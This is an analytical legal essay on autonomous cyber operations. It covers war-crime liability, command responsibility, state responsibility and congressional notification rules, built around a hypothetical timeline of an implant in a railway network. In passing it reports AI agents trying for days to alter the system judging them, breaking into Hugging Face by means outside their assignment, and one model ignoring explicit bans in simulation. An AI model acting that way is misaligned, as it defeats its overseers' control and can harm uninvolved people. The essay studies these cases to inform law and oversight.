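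Stopping an agent would be harder as well. AISI could end every run within an hour because the agents were running on its own machines. In the worked timeline, State A's agent runs on State B's machines. Suppose State A orders it on day 60 to disable two signalling servers and touch nothing else, and State B replaces both servers on day 150. The agent can no longer carry out the order, and some of the models in these tests would probably look for another way to achieve a similar result. State A could reduce the risk by programming the agent to shut down if it cannot find the two servers. It would have to keep the agent from changing that rule, since the agents at OpenAI spent days trying to alter the system that was judging them.

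## Who answers for the harm: operators, commanders, developers and states

If State A's AI agent ignores its limits and disables a hospital, no court can put the agent on trial. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression, has jurisdiction only over human beings. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) therefore treats AI as a tool that developers, operators and commanders may use to commit a crime. To convict one of them, a prosecutor has to prove what that person did, intended and knew at the time. State A can also be responsible, under separate rules that are mostly easier to satisfy.

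### Intent, knowledge and delay

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge for most crimes. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court takes this awareness to mean virtual certainty (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*). Knowing that harm is possible, or even likely, is not enough.

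The person must have this state of mind when acting. A soldier who fires a missile at a hospital either knows at that moment that it is a hospital or does not. With planted code, the knowledge may come after the act. Suppose an officer arms the payload on day 200, believing that the trains carry only troops, and learns on day 215 that they now carry refugees. If the payload waits for a command, whoever gives the command on day 230 acts with that knowledge and may commit a war crime. If the payload is set to start on a fixed date, the officer last acted 15 days before learning of the refugees. After that, the officer only failed to disarm it, and the Rome Statute has no general rule that makes omissions criminal. State A would have breached its duties on precautions, but it is doubtful whether anyone would have committed a crime.

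The date of the crime is also uncertain. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) states that the war crimes of intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects are complete when someone launches the attack, even if it harms nobody. The draft compares a cyber operation against a hospital with a missile fired across a border, but does not discuss code that lies dormant before it runs. The placement and trigger views therefore disagree in criminal law too, because an attack with a dated payload could be "launched" on day 200 or day 230.

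If the crime is complete only on day 230, arming the payload could still be an attempt, which requires "a substantial step" towards the crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues ask whether writing the code would be enough, or whether someone would also have to test it, trigger it or direct it at a target. Arming a payload inside a chosen network should count as an attempt on almost any reading, since the attackers have nothing left to do. Writing a general tool should not count if nobody has chosen a target yet.

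A person who voluntarily abandons an attempt before the crime is complete avoids punishment for the attempt. An officer who disarmed the payload on day 215 would benefit from this rule only if the crime was not already complete on day 200. Judges who want officers to disarm planted code therefore have a reason to treat the crime as complete only when the code is triggered, even if the duties to protect civilians begin earlier.

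### Four people on the worked timeline

Several people can commit a crime together if they share a plan and each makes an essential contribution. In an example from Wilmshurst and colleagues, one person scans for flaws, another writes the malware and a third decides when to use it. Someone who contributes less can be liable for assisting, but under the Rome Statute only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. (Under British law, a helper who does not care whether the crime happens can also be convicted.) A wider rule covers people who contribute to a group with a common criminal purpose, and knowing of the group's intention can be enough to make them liable. According to the draft policy, this rule may be especially effective against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes.

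| Person | Last act | Probable knowledge at the time | What could make the person guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before day 1, or later if the tool needs adapting | How the tool works and spreads, but perhaps not its target | Adapting it for a group known to be planning a war crime |
| Access operator | Day 60 | The way into the network, but perhaps not whether the aim is spying or sabotage | Helping with a plan to commit a war crime later |
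| Person who arms | Day 200 | The payload, the chosen machines and the results of 140 days of reconnaissance | Knowing that the payload will strike civilians unlawfully |
| Commander | Day 230, or the last day on which recall is possible | Subordinates' reports, and whatever else the commander asked to see | Ordering a war crime, or failing to prevent or punish one |

The access operator acts in peacetime, when nobody can commit a war crime. But a person can help with a crime before it happens, so the operator could be liable if a war crime followed and the operator had known of the plan on day 60. An operator who thought the implant was for copying timetables would not be liable.

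The developer may know better than anyone how the tool copies itself, while the person who arms it knows the rail network. Together they might have foreseen the damage to the hospital in State C, though neither could have alone. Criminal law does not normally combine what several people know, so dividing the work among them can leave nobody with a guilty mind. This can happen even when nobody is trying to avoid blame, because armed forces commonly restrict secret information to those who need it.

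On the facts of the timeline, probably none of the four is guilty of a war crime over the hospital. Nobody chose it as a target or was virtually certain that the tool would disable it. The person who armed the payload could be guilty if they had just read a report that a copy was already in the hospital's network and would run there on day 230. Even then, if the railway was the real target, the prosecutor would have to prove that this person knew the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol sets a stricter standard because it also covers harm that attackers should have expected. State A can therefore violate the law of armed conflict without anyone committing a war crime.

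### When people take a risk with civilians

Often, people who release software that may spread do not want to harm outsiders but accept the risk. Lawyers call it recklessness when someone knowingly takes an unjustified risk. NotPetya may be an example. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, it seemed to be aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, but it affected more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries.

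Article 30 probably does not cover recklessness. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the ICC's judgment against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, which excluded it. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that under customary law a person can commit the crime of attacking civilians recklessly. A national court that applied customary law might therefore convict someone the ICC would acquit.

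The draft policy narrows the difference by treating the choice of weapon as evidence of intent. Its example is the intentional use of a worm that spreads and can do serious, indiscriminate harm to many kinds of computer system. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who releases such a worm means to hit civilians along with the military target. This argument would suit a program like NotPetya if it were used in an armed conflict and endangered civilians. It would be weaker against State A if the developers had written the payload to run only on railway equipment and a coding mistake caused it to disable the hospital.

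AI agents raise the question of how likely harm must be for a commander to be responsible for it. If agents ignore an explicit ban as often as Mythos 5 did in simulation, a commander who releases ten independent agents will probably see at least one break the ban, but this is not virtually certain. With 100 agents, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew some agent would break the ban, even without knowing which one or whom it would harm. The argument has some force, because a commander who releases that many agents can hardly call a breach an accident. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the breach was virtually certain to harm civilians, and no court is known to have convicted anyone on this kind of reasoning.

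### The elements of command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for a crime without intending it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. The draft policy confirms that this applies to the commander of a military cyber unit.

The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Formal rank suggests this control but does not prove it. Judges also look at whether the superior could issue orders and have them obeyed, discipline or remove people, and send forces into action or withdraw them. State A's commander would normally have this control over the unit's own operators, but it would be harder to establish over a loose group of volunteer hackers.

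At the ICC, a military commander can be liable only if they knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". Earlier tribunals required that the commander had some information warning of the crimes. The ICC's standard is closer to negligence because it expects commanders to seek out that information. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. State A's choice between its army and a civilian intelligence agency could therefore determine whether careless supervision is criminal.

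Buchan and Tsagourias would not excuse commanders who fail to understand the technology. They expect a commander to question what a tool reports, follow up on known defects and install available updates that help it distinguish civilian networks. But they would not infer actual knowledge from reports that are unintelligible or too numerous to manage. A commander who receives 4,000 reports and misses one about a hospital may not have known what it said, but probably should have if the operation was set up to produce more reports than anyone could read.

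The commander must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures available. Before release, these include testing the tool and limiting where and for how long it can operate. Afterwards, the commander may have to correct the tool's code or shut the tool down. If the tool is in a closed network and nobody can reach it, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander may have to tell the enemy it is there. This could be the only measure left, though armed forces would probably resist it more than any other.

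Finally, the crimes must have occurred "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. ICC judges disagreed about what this means in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese militia leader, whom the court convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018. Some thought it was enough that proper control would very probably have prevented the crimes, and others thought no causal link was needed. A strict causal requirement would make little sense for the duty to punish, since nobody can cause a crime by failing to punish it afterwards.

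A long operation may have more than one commander. Suppose a new one takes over on day 210, finds the payload armed and knows that it will unlawfully harm civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that this commander must take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. They would also require a new commander to deal with crimes committed under a predecessor, but international courts have so far held that the commander must have been in control when the crimes occurred.

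Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that if subordinates cannot anticipate what their tools will do, they lack the necessary intent, and their superiors have no crime to answer for. The commander of the officer who armed the payload before learning about the refugees may therefore also escape liability, even if the commander could easily have had the payload disarmed.

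### Whether software can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias treat the autonomous cyber weapon as the subordinate. They argue that a weapon, like a soldier, works within a system of orders, supervision and correction, although the commander controls it by technical means. In their view, the "crime" in Article 28 need only be the outward wrongful act, such as an attack on a civilian network. They compare the weapon with a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may not be guilty, but a commander who failed to prevent the killing would still be responsible. They also suggest that software could meet the mental requirement itself, because it can detect circumstances and predict the results of its actions.

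If Buchan and Tsagourias are right, a commander could be criminally liable for negligently failing to prevent harm by an autonomous weapon. That would cover many cases that Article 30 does not. But extending command responsibility from soldiers to software is hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute. Article 28 concerns crimes committed by "forces", and only people can commit crimes under the Statute. Buchan and Tsagourias call a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon analogous to that with a soldier, and the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Article 28 does not strictly define a crime, but judges would probably be just as cautious about extending it.

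The comparison between software and an impaired soldier is also imperfect. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on soldiers, and an impairment may excuse a soldier from punishment for breaching them. Software has no duties under that law, so it has no guilt that an impairment could excuse.

It can also be difficult to establish whether a commander controlled a weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander does not control a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. They distinguish it from one that carries out an order differently than expected because of how it processes information. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could fit either description, because they pursued their assigned tasks by means they knew were outside the assignment. A commander's liability should not depend on whether a court emphasises the assigned task or the unauthorised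 means.

Buchan and Tsagourias also say that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon without being able to control it or reliably predict its behaviour. This is sound advice, but it does not solve the problem with their argument, because without effective control there is no superior-subordinate relationship, and the court never reaches the question of what a reasonable commander would have done. Their theory works best for closely supervised tools, where other rules are also easiest to apply, and least well for an agent that has lost contact in a foreign network.

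### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is the possibility that nobody is criminally responsible for what an autonomous system does. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) explains that a war crime requires a guilty mind, and that when an algorithm carries out the act, there may be no human who had one. Jain adds that McFarland's view of autonomy as a form of control does not necessarily solve this problem.

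One reply is that whoever chose to release a tool whose behaviour they could not predict should answer for that choice. This identifies the right person. An army could discipline an officer for a careless release, and a national court could convict the officer under a law that covers recklessness. An ICC prosecutor, however, would still have to prove intent, and an officer who took a bad risk may not have intended the result.

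Part of the gap is not new, since soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill civilians through honest mistakes, which are usually not crimes. AI agents add cases in which software does something that would be criminal if a person did it. A human hacker who continued as Mythos 5 did, while able to say that a real person would be harmed, would be in serious legal trouble.

The prosecutor's office has recognised the problem but not solved it. In its draft, the office mentions autonomous tools with effects that neither their designers nor their users intended or even foresaw, and says that such cases would have to follow the same principles as any other, including the requirement of a guilty mind. Carpenter, as summarised by the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore, calls this a catch-all approach that does not deal with the absence of human responsibility. Comments on the website of the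 ICC's bar association, the ICCBA, include a request for the office to explain how Articles 25 and 28 apply to semi-autonomous or opaque systems.

The office issued its final policy on 3 December 2025. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the office recognises in the policy the need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility. The policy does not bind the judges, and no ICC judgment has yet dealt with an autonomous AI system.

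Jain suggests that criminal responsibility may be inappropriate in the cases that remain, and that the law is better enforced against the warring parties. This could compensate victims without stretching criminal law. It would also put less pressure on the officer who decides whether to release the agent, because the state would pay the compensation.

### Why state responsibility is easier

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. If a State A soldier on duty releases an agent, everything the agent does in the operation is therefore State A's conduct, including steps that no person chose. Under Article 7, this holds even if the soldier exceeded orders. State A could not avoid responsibility by showing that it had told the agent to leave hospitals alone.

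State C also does not need to identify the soldier, and it has to prove a guilty mind only if the rule that State A broke requires one. It must still show that State A broke a rule, such as the duty to respect State C's sovereignty or neutrality, and it needs a court or political process in which to press the claim. Many disputes between states never reach a court, because a court can hear them only if both states consent.

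Proxies are more difficult. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for violations by the contra rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The Yugoslavia tribunal later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected it for state responsibility in 2007. Supplying a hacker group with tools is therefore probably not enough, while choosing its targets and directing the operation would be. (Effective control in command responsibility is a different test, which concerns control over people.)

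The result is the same when soldiers use software that a contractor only supplied. It is less clear if the contractor runs the operation. If a law gives the company governmental powers, Article 5 attributes its conduct to the state, and Article 7 covers cases in which the company exceeds its authority. Otherwise State C has to rely on Article 8, to which Article 7 does not apply. If the agent disables the clinic against instructions, State A is responsible if a soldier released it, but could plausibly deny responsibility if a contractor did. This gives states an incentive to outsource the operations that are most likely to go wrong.

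Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* points out that proxies can be criminally responsible whether or not a state is responsible for their conduct. Proxies also cannot claim the immunity that soldiers, as state officials, may invoke in foreign courts, although it is disputed whether that immunity covers international crimes.

### Proof and distance

A criminal court must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person carried out or ordered the operation. Jain notes that lawyers who put a figure on this standard usually choose 90 to 95 per cent certainty, but that juries in empirical studies often convicted when they thought guilt was only 50 to 75 per cent likely. ICC judges also disagree about whether to test each piece of evidence separately or consider all of it together, and the second approach makes conviction easier. Jain argues for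 recognising that the standard is less fixed than it sounds, not for lowering it.

Some writers favour a lower standard of proof for claims against states, requiring only that the state's responsibility be more likely than not. The same evidence could then establish State A's responsibility without being enough to convict any of its officers. In the Polish case, well-equipped investigators disagreed about which group had attacked the energy sites, so proving which member of the group did what would be even harder. Digital records can show who approved each step, but State A would hold the most useful ones.

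The crime of directing an attack against civilians does not require any harm, so the prosecutor does not have to trace a death back to the code. Murder does require that link, but the ICC Office of the Prosecutor accepts indirect means that are "sufficiently proximate", such as hacking a power grid, if the attacker meant to kill or knew that people would die in the ordinary course of events. The office's draft does not specify how many steps between the attack and the death are too many. Months of delay should not matter by themselves, because a payload set for day 230 does what someone intended on day 200. Unplanned steps are a stronger reason to doubt causation, especially if the code reached the hospital through machines that nobody in State A knew about.

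Distance also affects whether the ICC can hear a case. If State C has joined the court, harm at its hospital may give the court jurisdiction even if State A and State B have not joined. Under the draft, the assessment would include how directly the conduct caused the harm and how serious the harm was. The draft indicates that jurisdiction would probably not be based solely on data passing through a country's cables or servers.

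If the hospital left a known flaw unrepaired, or its backups failed, that would not normally excuse State A from paying compensation. But under Article 39 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the hospital's own negligence could reduce the amount State A has to pay.

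## Who approves an operation, and when legislatures and overseers are told

Courts deal with an operation only after it has done harm, but ministers, commanders and legislators can sometimes change or stop it earlier if they know about it. The United States has published detailed rules on who must know and when. These rules depend on whether an operation counts as military or intelligence work, and on when it counts as having taken place.

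### American approval since 2012

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, signed in October 2012, was secret until The Guardian published a leaked copy the next year. It required the president's own approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property, or retaliation against the United States. Several departments reviewed each proposal first. The directive treated spying separately and defined it to include collecting information for future operations. Operators could therefore map a foreign railway for later sabotage and go through the strictest procedure only when someone planned the sabotage itself.

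Military officials found this procedure slow. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which reportedly lets the defence secretary approve some operations without asking the president each time. The memorandum was classified. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, cites a report that members of Congress struggled for months to get access before the White House showed it to them in March 2020. Until then, for about a year and a half, the legislators overseeing these operations could not read the rules for approving them.

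CyberScoop reported in 2022 that the Biden administration was revising the memorandum to give the White House and the State Department more say, while leaving most of the Pentagon's authority in place. The government has not published either version in full, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which operations the defence secretary may approve alone.

### Why secret preparation counts as military activity

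Two titles of the U.S. Code, which compiles federal law, are the main regulations on American secret action abroad. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers much of the work of the intelligence agencies. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that Congress learns about activities under each title differently. A covert action is meant to influence conditions abroad without the US role becoming apparent. The president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary, and the intelligence committees must generally be told beforehand. Congress developed these rules after revelations about the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the 1970s, and tightened them after two presidents had kept operations secret from lawmakers.

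"Traditional military activities" are an exception to the definition of covert action. DeVine describes them as taking place under a military chain of command, in a current or expected conflict in which the overall US role is public. A particular operation can still be clandestine, meaning that the armed forces hide the operation itself. The armed services committees oversee these activities and usually hear about secret operations after they have begun, often in a briefing on a larger campaign.

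Planted code was hard to classify. In 2011, a congressional committee acknowledged "a lack of historical precedent" for what counts as traditional military activity in cyberspace, in a statement quoted in emptywheel's blog post *congress to dod you must start briefing us on cyberwar now* (2011).

In 2018 Congress amended section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, so that a clandestine military cyber operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity". The definition includes "associated preparatory actions". The president or the defence secretary must have authorised the operation, and it must serve one of several broad purposes. One is to carry out a plan approved "in anticipation of hostilities", but the same clause also covers operations carried out "as directed" by either official. The section also confirms that the armed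 forces may act where there are no hostilities, including for "preparation of the environment", the military term for groundwork for later operations.

If State A followed American law, its implant on day 60 would therefore be a traditional military activity, even with the war still 130 days away. The president would not have to sign a finding, and the intelligence committees would not have to hear about it first. If the CIA placed the same code in the same network to sabotage the trains, it would normally need both a signed finding and advance notice to the committees. If the CIA only wanted to copy timetables, the operation would fall under a separate exception for intelligence collection. How much Congress hears in advance depends on which agency places the implant and why, not on the type of implant.

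Section 394 requires the defence secretary to brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers every quarter on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones.

### The two 48-hour rules

Sections 395 and 396 began as a 2017 bill sponsored by leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and one of its subcommittees. The sponsors wanted Congress to be told about cyber operations, as it already was about other sensitive military operations outside war zones. Federal News Network reported at the time that the bill's exception for covert action left it unclear how many operations the military would have to disclose.

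Section 394 has since removed much of that doubt. A clandestine military operation that meets the section's definition is not a covert action, so the covert action exception to sections 395 and 396 does not apply to it. The 2018 amendment therefore freed the military from having to tell the intelligence committees about such operations in advance, while keeping more operations under the rules that require it to tell the defence committees afterwards.

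Section 395, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" no later than 48 hours "following such operation". The operation can be offensive or defensive, but it has to meet three conditions:

- **Who acts.** The US armed forces carry it out.
- **Intended effect.** They intend a "cyber effect" against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including the country's armed forces and its proxies elsewhere. US forces must not be in hostilities with that opponent, or the government must not have publicly acknowledged the hostilities.
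- **Risk.** Somebody has rated at least one risk as medium or high. The risks are collateral effects, a gain or loss of intelligence, political retaliation, and unintended detection. The secretary can also decide that an operation deserves notice whatever its ratings.

The section does not define "cyber effect" or specify who rates the risks. The retaliation rating comes from an assessment in the military's own plan, so the people who want to carry out an operation may largely determine whether Congress must be told about it promptly. A low risk of detection also makes notice less likely to be required, so a very well hidden implant is less likely to meet the test than a poorly hidden one, though it may stay in place longer.

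Section 396 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the same committees within 48 hours of the "use as a weapon" of any cyber capability that a military department has approved for such use under international law. The Pentagon must also send them the combined results of its legal reviews every quarter. The 2017 bill would have required notice of each favourable legal conclusion within 48 hours, so Congress gets slower and less detailed reports on these reviews than the bill proposed.

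Neither section applies to covert action or to training exercises that every affected country has consented to. Section 395 also excludes acknowledged hostilities, but section 396 still applies during them.

| Kind of activity | Who hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Generally before it starts |
| Clandestine military activity (section 394) | Defence committees | At the quarterly briefing |
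| Sensitive military cyber operation (section 395) | Defence committees | Within 48 hours "following such operation" |
| Use of an approved capability as a weapon (section 396) | Defence committees | Within 48 hours of the use |

### How an implant can escape prompt notice

The table below applies both 48-hour rules to the worked timeline, assuming that State A's armed forces run the operation under American law and that State A publicly acknowledges the war when it begins on day 190.

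| Day | Section 395 | Section 396 |
|---|---|---|
| 60: implant | Notice by day 62 if the placement is itself an operation with an intended effect and a medium or high risk, otherwise none | None, because nobody has used a weapon |
| 200: arming | None, because State A has acknowledged the war | Probably none, unless setting a date or condition counts as use |
| 230: trigger | None, for the same reason | Notice by day 232, if lawyers approved the tool as a weapon |

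State A's defence ministry could avoid giving notice on day 60 by saying that the implant is only meant to keep access, so there is no intended effect. US doctrine supports this, because it classes such work as exploitation rather than attack. The ministry could also accept that it intends an effect but rate every risk as low.

The third way depends on the words "following such operation". If the operation includes everything from the first entry to the disabling of the railway, it is not over on day 60, and the 48 hours begin on day 230 at the earliest. By then State A is in an acknowledged war with State B, and section 395 arguably no longer applies. State A could place code in a foreign railway in peacetime, use it in wartime and never owe notice under section 395. The better reading is that each step the armed forces take with a later effect in mind is a separate operation, because Congress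 wanted to be told about operations outside active hostilities. But the text does not say so, and the ministry would be interpreting it in secret.

Section 396 would normally cover the trigger on day 230, but it also has a gap, because it applies only to capabilities that a military department has approved for use as weapons. American soldiers who cut off a country's electricity by hand with stolen passwords, much as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015, might not have used any approved capability. The dispute over whether code can be a weapon leaves further room to argue about what the section covers.

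The damage to the hospital in State C would not require a separate notice under section 395. State A is not at war with State C, but it did not intend an effect there, and unintended harm counts only towards the risk test. A section 396 notice about the railway might mention the hospital, because that notice would be due a day after the hospital's computers failed. Neither section specifies what a notice must contain.

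Congress should still learn of the implant from the quarterly briefing, which would probably take place before the war. But one implant may get very little attention in a briefing on three months of activity, and a legislator who objects would have to get the armed forces to remove something already in place.

If an AI agent is out of contact when it triggers the payload on day 230, the ministry may not even know that it has used a weapon, and so may be unable to report the use within 48 hours. The first public sign may be a failure of State B's trains.

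### American code in Russia's grid

In June 2019 David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in The New York Times that the United States had stepped up its intrusions into Russia's electric power grid. Current and former officials told them that American operators had been probing the grid's control systems since at least 2012 and were now placing potentially crippling malware there, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for conflict. Sanger and Perlroth linked the work to the authority over clandestine military activity that Congress had granted in 2018.

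Two administration officials told the reporters they believed President Trump had not been briefed in any detail. Others described a reluctance to tell him much, for fear that he might cancel the operations or discuss them with foreign officials. Trump called the article "a virtual act of treason" on Twitter and said it was not true. But officials at his National Security Council had told the newspaper they had no national security concerns about the details it planned to publish.

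The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The sources were anonymous, and the president did not specify whether he was denying the intrusions or denying that he was unaware of them. The council's response fits several explanations, including that it wanted Russia to read the story.

The law may not have required anyone to tell the president. Under Section 394, either the president or the secretary can authorise an operation, so an implant approved only by the secretary could be lawful without the president's knowledge. Delegation of this kind is usually justified by the need for speed. If officials used it to keep the president from interfering, they removed the only elected person in the chain of command from a decision that might have provoked a nuclear power. The Times did not establish whether the defence committees had been notified.

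### The War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is the main American law on Congress's role in starting military action. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves the action. The resolution was written for troops, and Deeks concludes that it quite clearly does not apply to most cyber operations.

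Successive administrations have also held that the president needs Congress's approval in advance only for conflicts large enough to be "war in a constitutional sense". That test depends largely on the number of troops and their circumstances. An operator at a desk in Maryland is in little danger, so on this reasoning even a very destructive operation might not qualify. Deeks quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who points out that if war powers exist mainly to protect American lives, cyber attacks "would barely register at all".

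This reasoning is too narrow, because Congress also has an interest in whether the country ends up at war, and an operation that is safe for the people who carry it out can still lead to retaliation against others. Congress has not corrected the reasoning. Sections 394, 395 and 396 each say they do not change the War Powers Resolution. A president who disables another country's railway in peacetime may therefore have to notify only four committees in writing, rather than Congress as a whole.

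Congress gave a limited advance authorisation in 2018. If Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks on the United States, the president and defence secretary may authorise Cyber Command to disrupt it in foreign networks. Deeks notes that this could restrain automated responses, because a system has to identify the attacker before acting under the authorisation. A later law weakens that restraint. Since December 2022, the president has been able to authorise such operations against any foreign power's campaign targeting the government or critical infrastructure, according to notes to section 394 in the U.S. Code.

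### Deeks on autonomy and accountability

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that autonomous cyber capabilities will make it still harder for legislatures to influence decisions about force. She believes their influence matters for the quality of the decisions as well as for democratic principle. Research on war suggests that mature democracies seldom fight one another and tend to win their wars against autocracies. One explanation is that having to justify a war in public leads governments to avoid some bad wars.

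She first argues that legislators may not know an autonomous system exists, because budget laws seldom describe weapons in detail. If they do know, they may not understand it, and even its operators may struggle to. In 2013 the US director of national intelligence explained that officials had misdescribed a telephone surveillance programme to the court supervising it, partly because different parts of the National Security Agency understood the programme differently. Smaller parliaments have fewer resources for finding out. Hungary's defence committee, for example, had a budget of €4,000 in 2004.

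Her second point is that once a state has released an autonomous system that can do serious damage in foreign networks, nobody can consult the legislature about its individual actions. States want such systems largely because they act faster than people. Notice within 48 hours does not solve the problem, because two automated systems could escalate a dispute long before then.

The third concerns oversight afterwards. Journalists can visit a battlefield and interview soldiers, but they cannot do this with an exchange between programs. Investigators would have to reconstruct such an exchange from technical records and explain it to non-engineers.

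Deeks also expects power to shift inside governments. Defence ministries build and run these systems, so they may gain influence at the expense of foreign and justice ministries. But she thinks diplomats and civilian lawyers might take part in choices that soldiers used to make in the field, because programmers have to write legal and political limits into a system beforehand. She adds that a transparent algorithm may be easier to audit than a human decision-maker.

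Deeks's argument is convincing for automated defence, where software may have to respond within seconds, but less so for pre-positioned code. State A has 170 days between placing its implant and triggering the payload, enough time to brief a committee many times. If it does not, the cause is its reporting rules or its reluctance, not the speed of the software. Deeks recognises this opportunity when she writes that legislatures would be within their rights to ask where their armed forces and intelligence services are poised to act.

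Developments since 2020 only partly support her concern about audits. OpenAI's investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 incident from the agents' written reasoning, though they needed AI to read most of it. A committee with a few cleared staff would have much more trouble, and an agent that has lost contact inside an enemy network may leave the committee no records.

### Secrecy and speed

Governments have good reasons to tell few people about an implant. As with legal reviews, a leak could help the target repair the flaw, and the operators might lose years of work. The target might also learn enough to find similar code elsewhere.

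Some operations also need quick approval. A flaw may be exploitable for only a few days, and a government under attack cannot wait for a vote. Most constitutions that require a legislature's approval for military action make an exception for emergencies. Executives are also better organised than legislatures to handle classified information and react at short notice, as Deeks accepts.

Secrecy is a reason to tell few people, but not to tell them late, because a committee that can keep a secret on day 232 can also keep it on day 60. Sections 395 and 396 already require the committees to have procedures for protecting what they receive. Speed is a reason to let a commander act first and report later, but only when the action is urgent. Neither reason justifies leaving the responsible committees unaware of an implant that has been in a network for four months. More notices do create more chances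 of a leak, which is a reason to keep the notices short and send them to few people.

### What changed in 2026

American policy in 2026 moved towards more frequent use of cyber operations. In March, the White House published a cyber strategy that treats offensive operations as a routine tool of statecraft and continues a trend that began in 2018, according to The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said in September that commanders' demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". She described these operations both as part of conventional combat and as an option below the level of armed conflict (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

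The Pentagon's own cyber strategy, its first since 2023, was due that month. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* describes a plan to prepare cyber operations alongside airstrikes and expand the use of AI. It mentions no change in who approves operations or who is told about them. The plan could still affect oversight, because if more operations take place within acknowledged hostilities, fewer will fall under section 395. Congress would then depend more on section 396, which leaves unclear what counts as a weapon.

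Public acknowledgement does not always reveal what a cyber operation did either. President Trump said that a cyber attack had caused power cuts during the operation to seize Venezuela's former president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain the power cuts, so outsiders still do not know whether any code was used or, if so, what it did.

In August the administration also moved to let approved American companies act against foreign targets. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) likens this to privateering, the old practice of licensing private ships to attack an enemy. Defense One describes the targets as cybercriminal groups and says that the government must approve each operation. Section 395 would probably not cover these operations, for two reasons. The armed forces do not carry them out,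 and a criminal gang is neither a country nor a terrorist organisation unless it works as a state's proxy or the government designates it as terrorist.

The notification rules have changed little. In the official text of August 2025, section 395 was last amended in January 2021 and section 396 in 2018. The 2021 amendment replaced a test based on where an operation's effects would occur with one based on whom the operation is against. Congress passes a new defence authorisation act every year, so the wording may have changed since August 2025. Congress has kept adding powers through these acts. A 2023 provision, for example, allows military cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people into the United States.

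### Germany

German law comes closer than American law to defining deployment. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that the armed forces need the prior approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to deploy abroad for non-defensive purposes. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, there is an *Einsatz*, usually translated as "deployment", when soldiers are involved in an armed undertaking or can expect to be. The act expressly excludes planning and preparatory measures.

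By that definition, State A's implant would probably count as preparation, and the Bundestag would have no vote on it. A payload that wrecks signalling equipment more plausibly counts as an armed undertaking, but the act was written with soldiers and guns in mind. A soldier who triggers the payload from a barracks in Germany carries no weapon in the ordinary sense and has not gone abroad. The government has said that the same legal conditions apply to the armed forces in cyberspace as elsewhere, but this does not settle when using code counts as an armed undertaking.

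In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then promptly seek the Bundestag's approval. The Constitutional Court narrowed this duty in 2015, in a case about the evacuation of civilians from Libya. It held that if an operation ends before the Bundestag can consider it, the government must still inform the members but does not need their approval. This makes sense for a rescue flight, since a later vote cannot undo it. But if the same reasoning applied to cyber operations whose payloads run for two seconds, the government could nearly always inform the Bundestag afterwards instead of seeking its approval.

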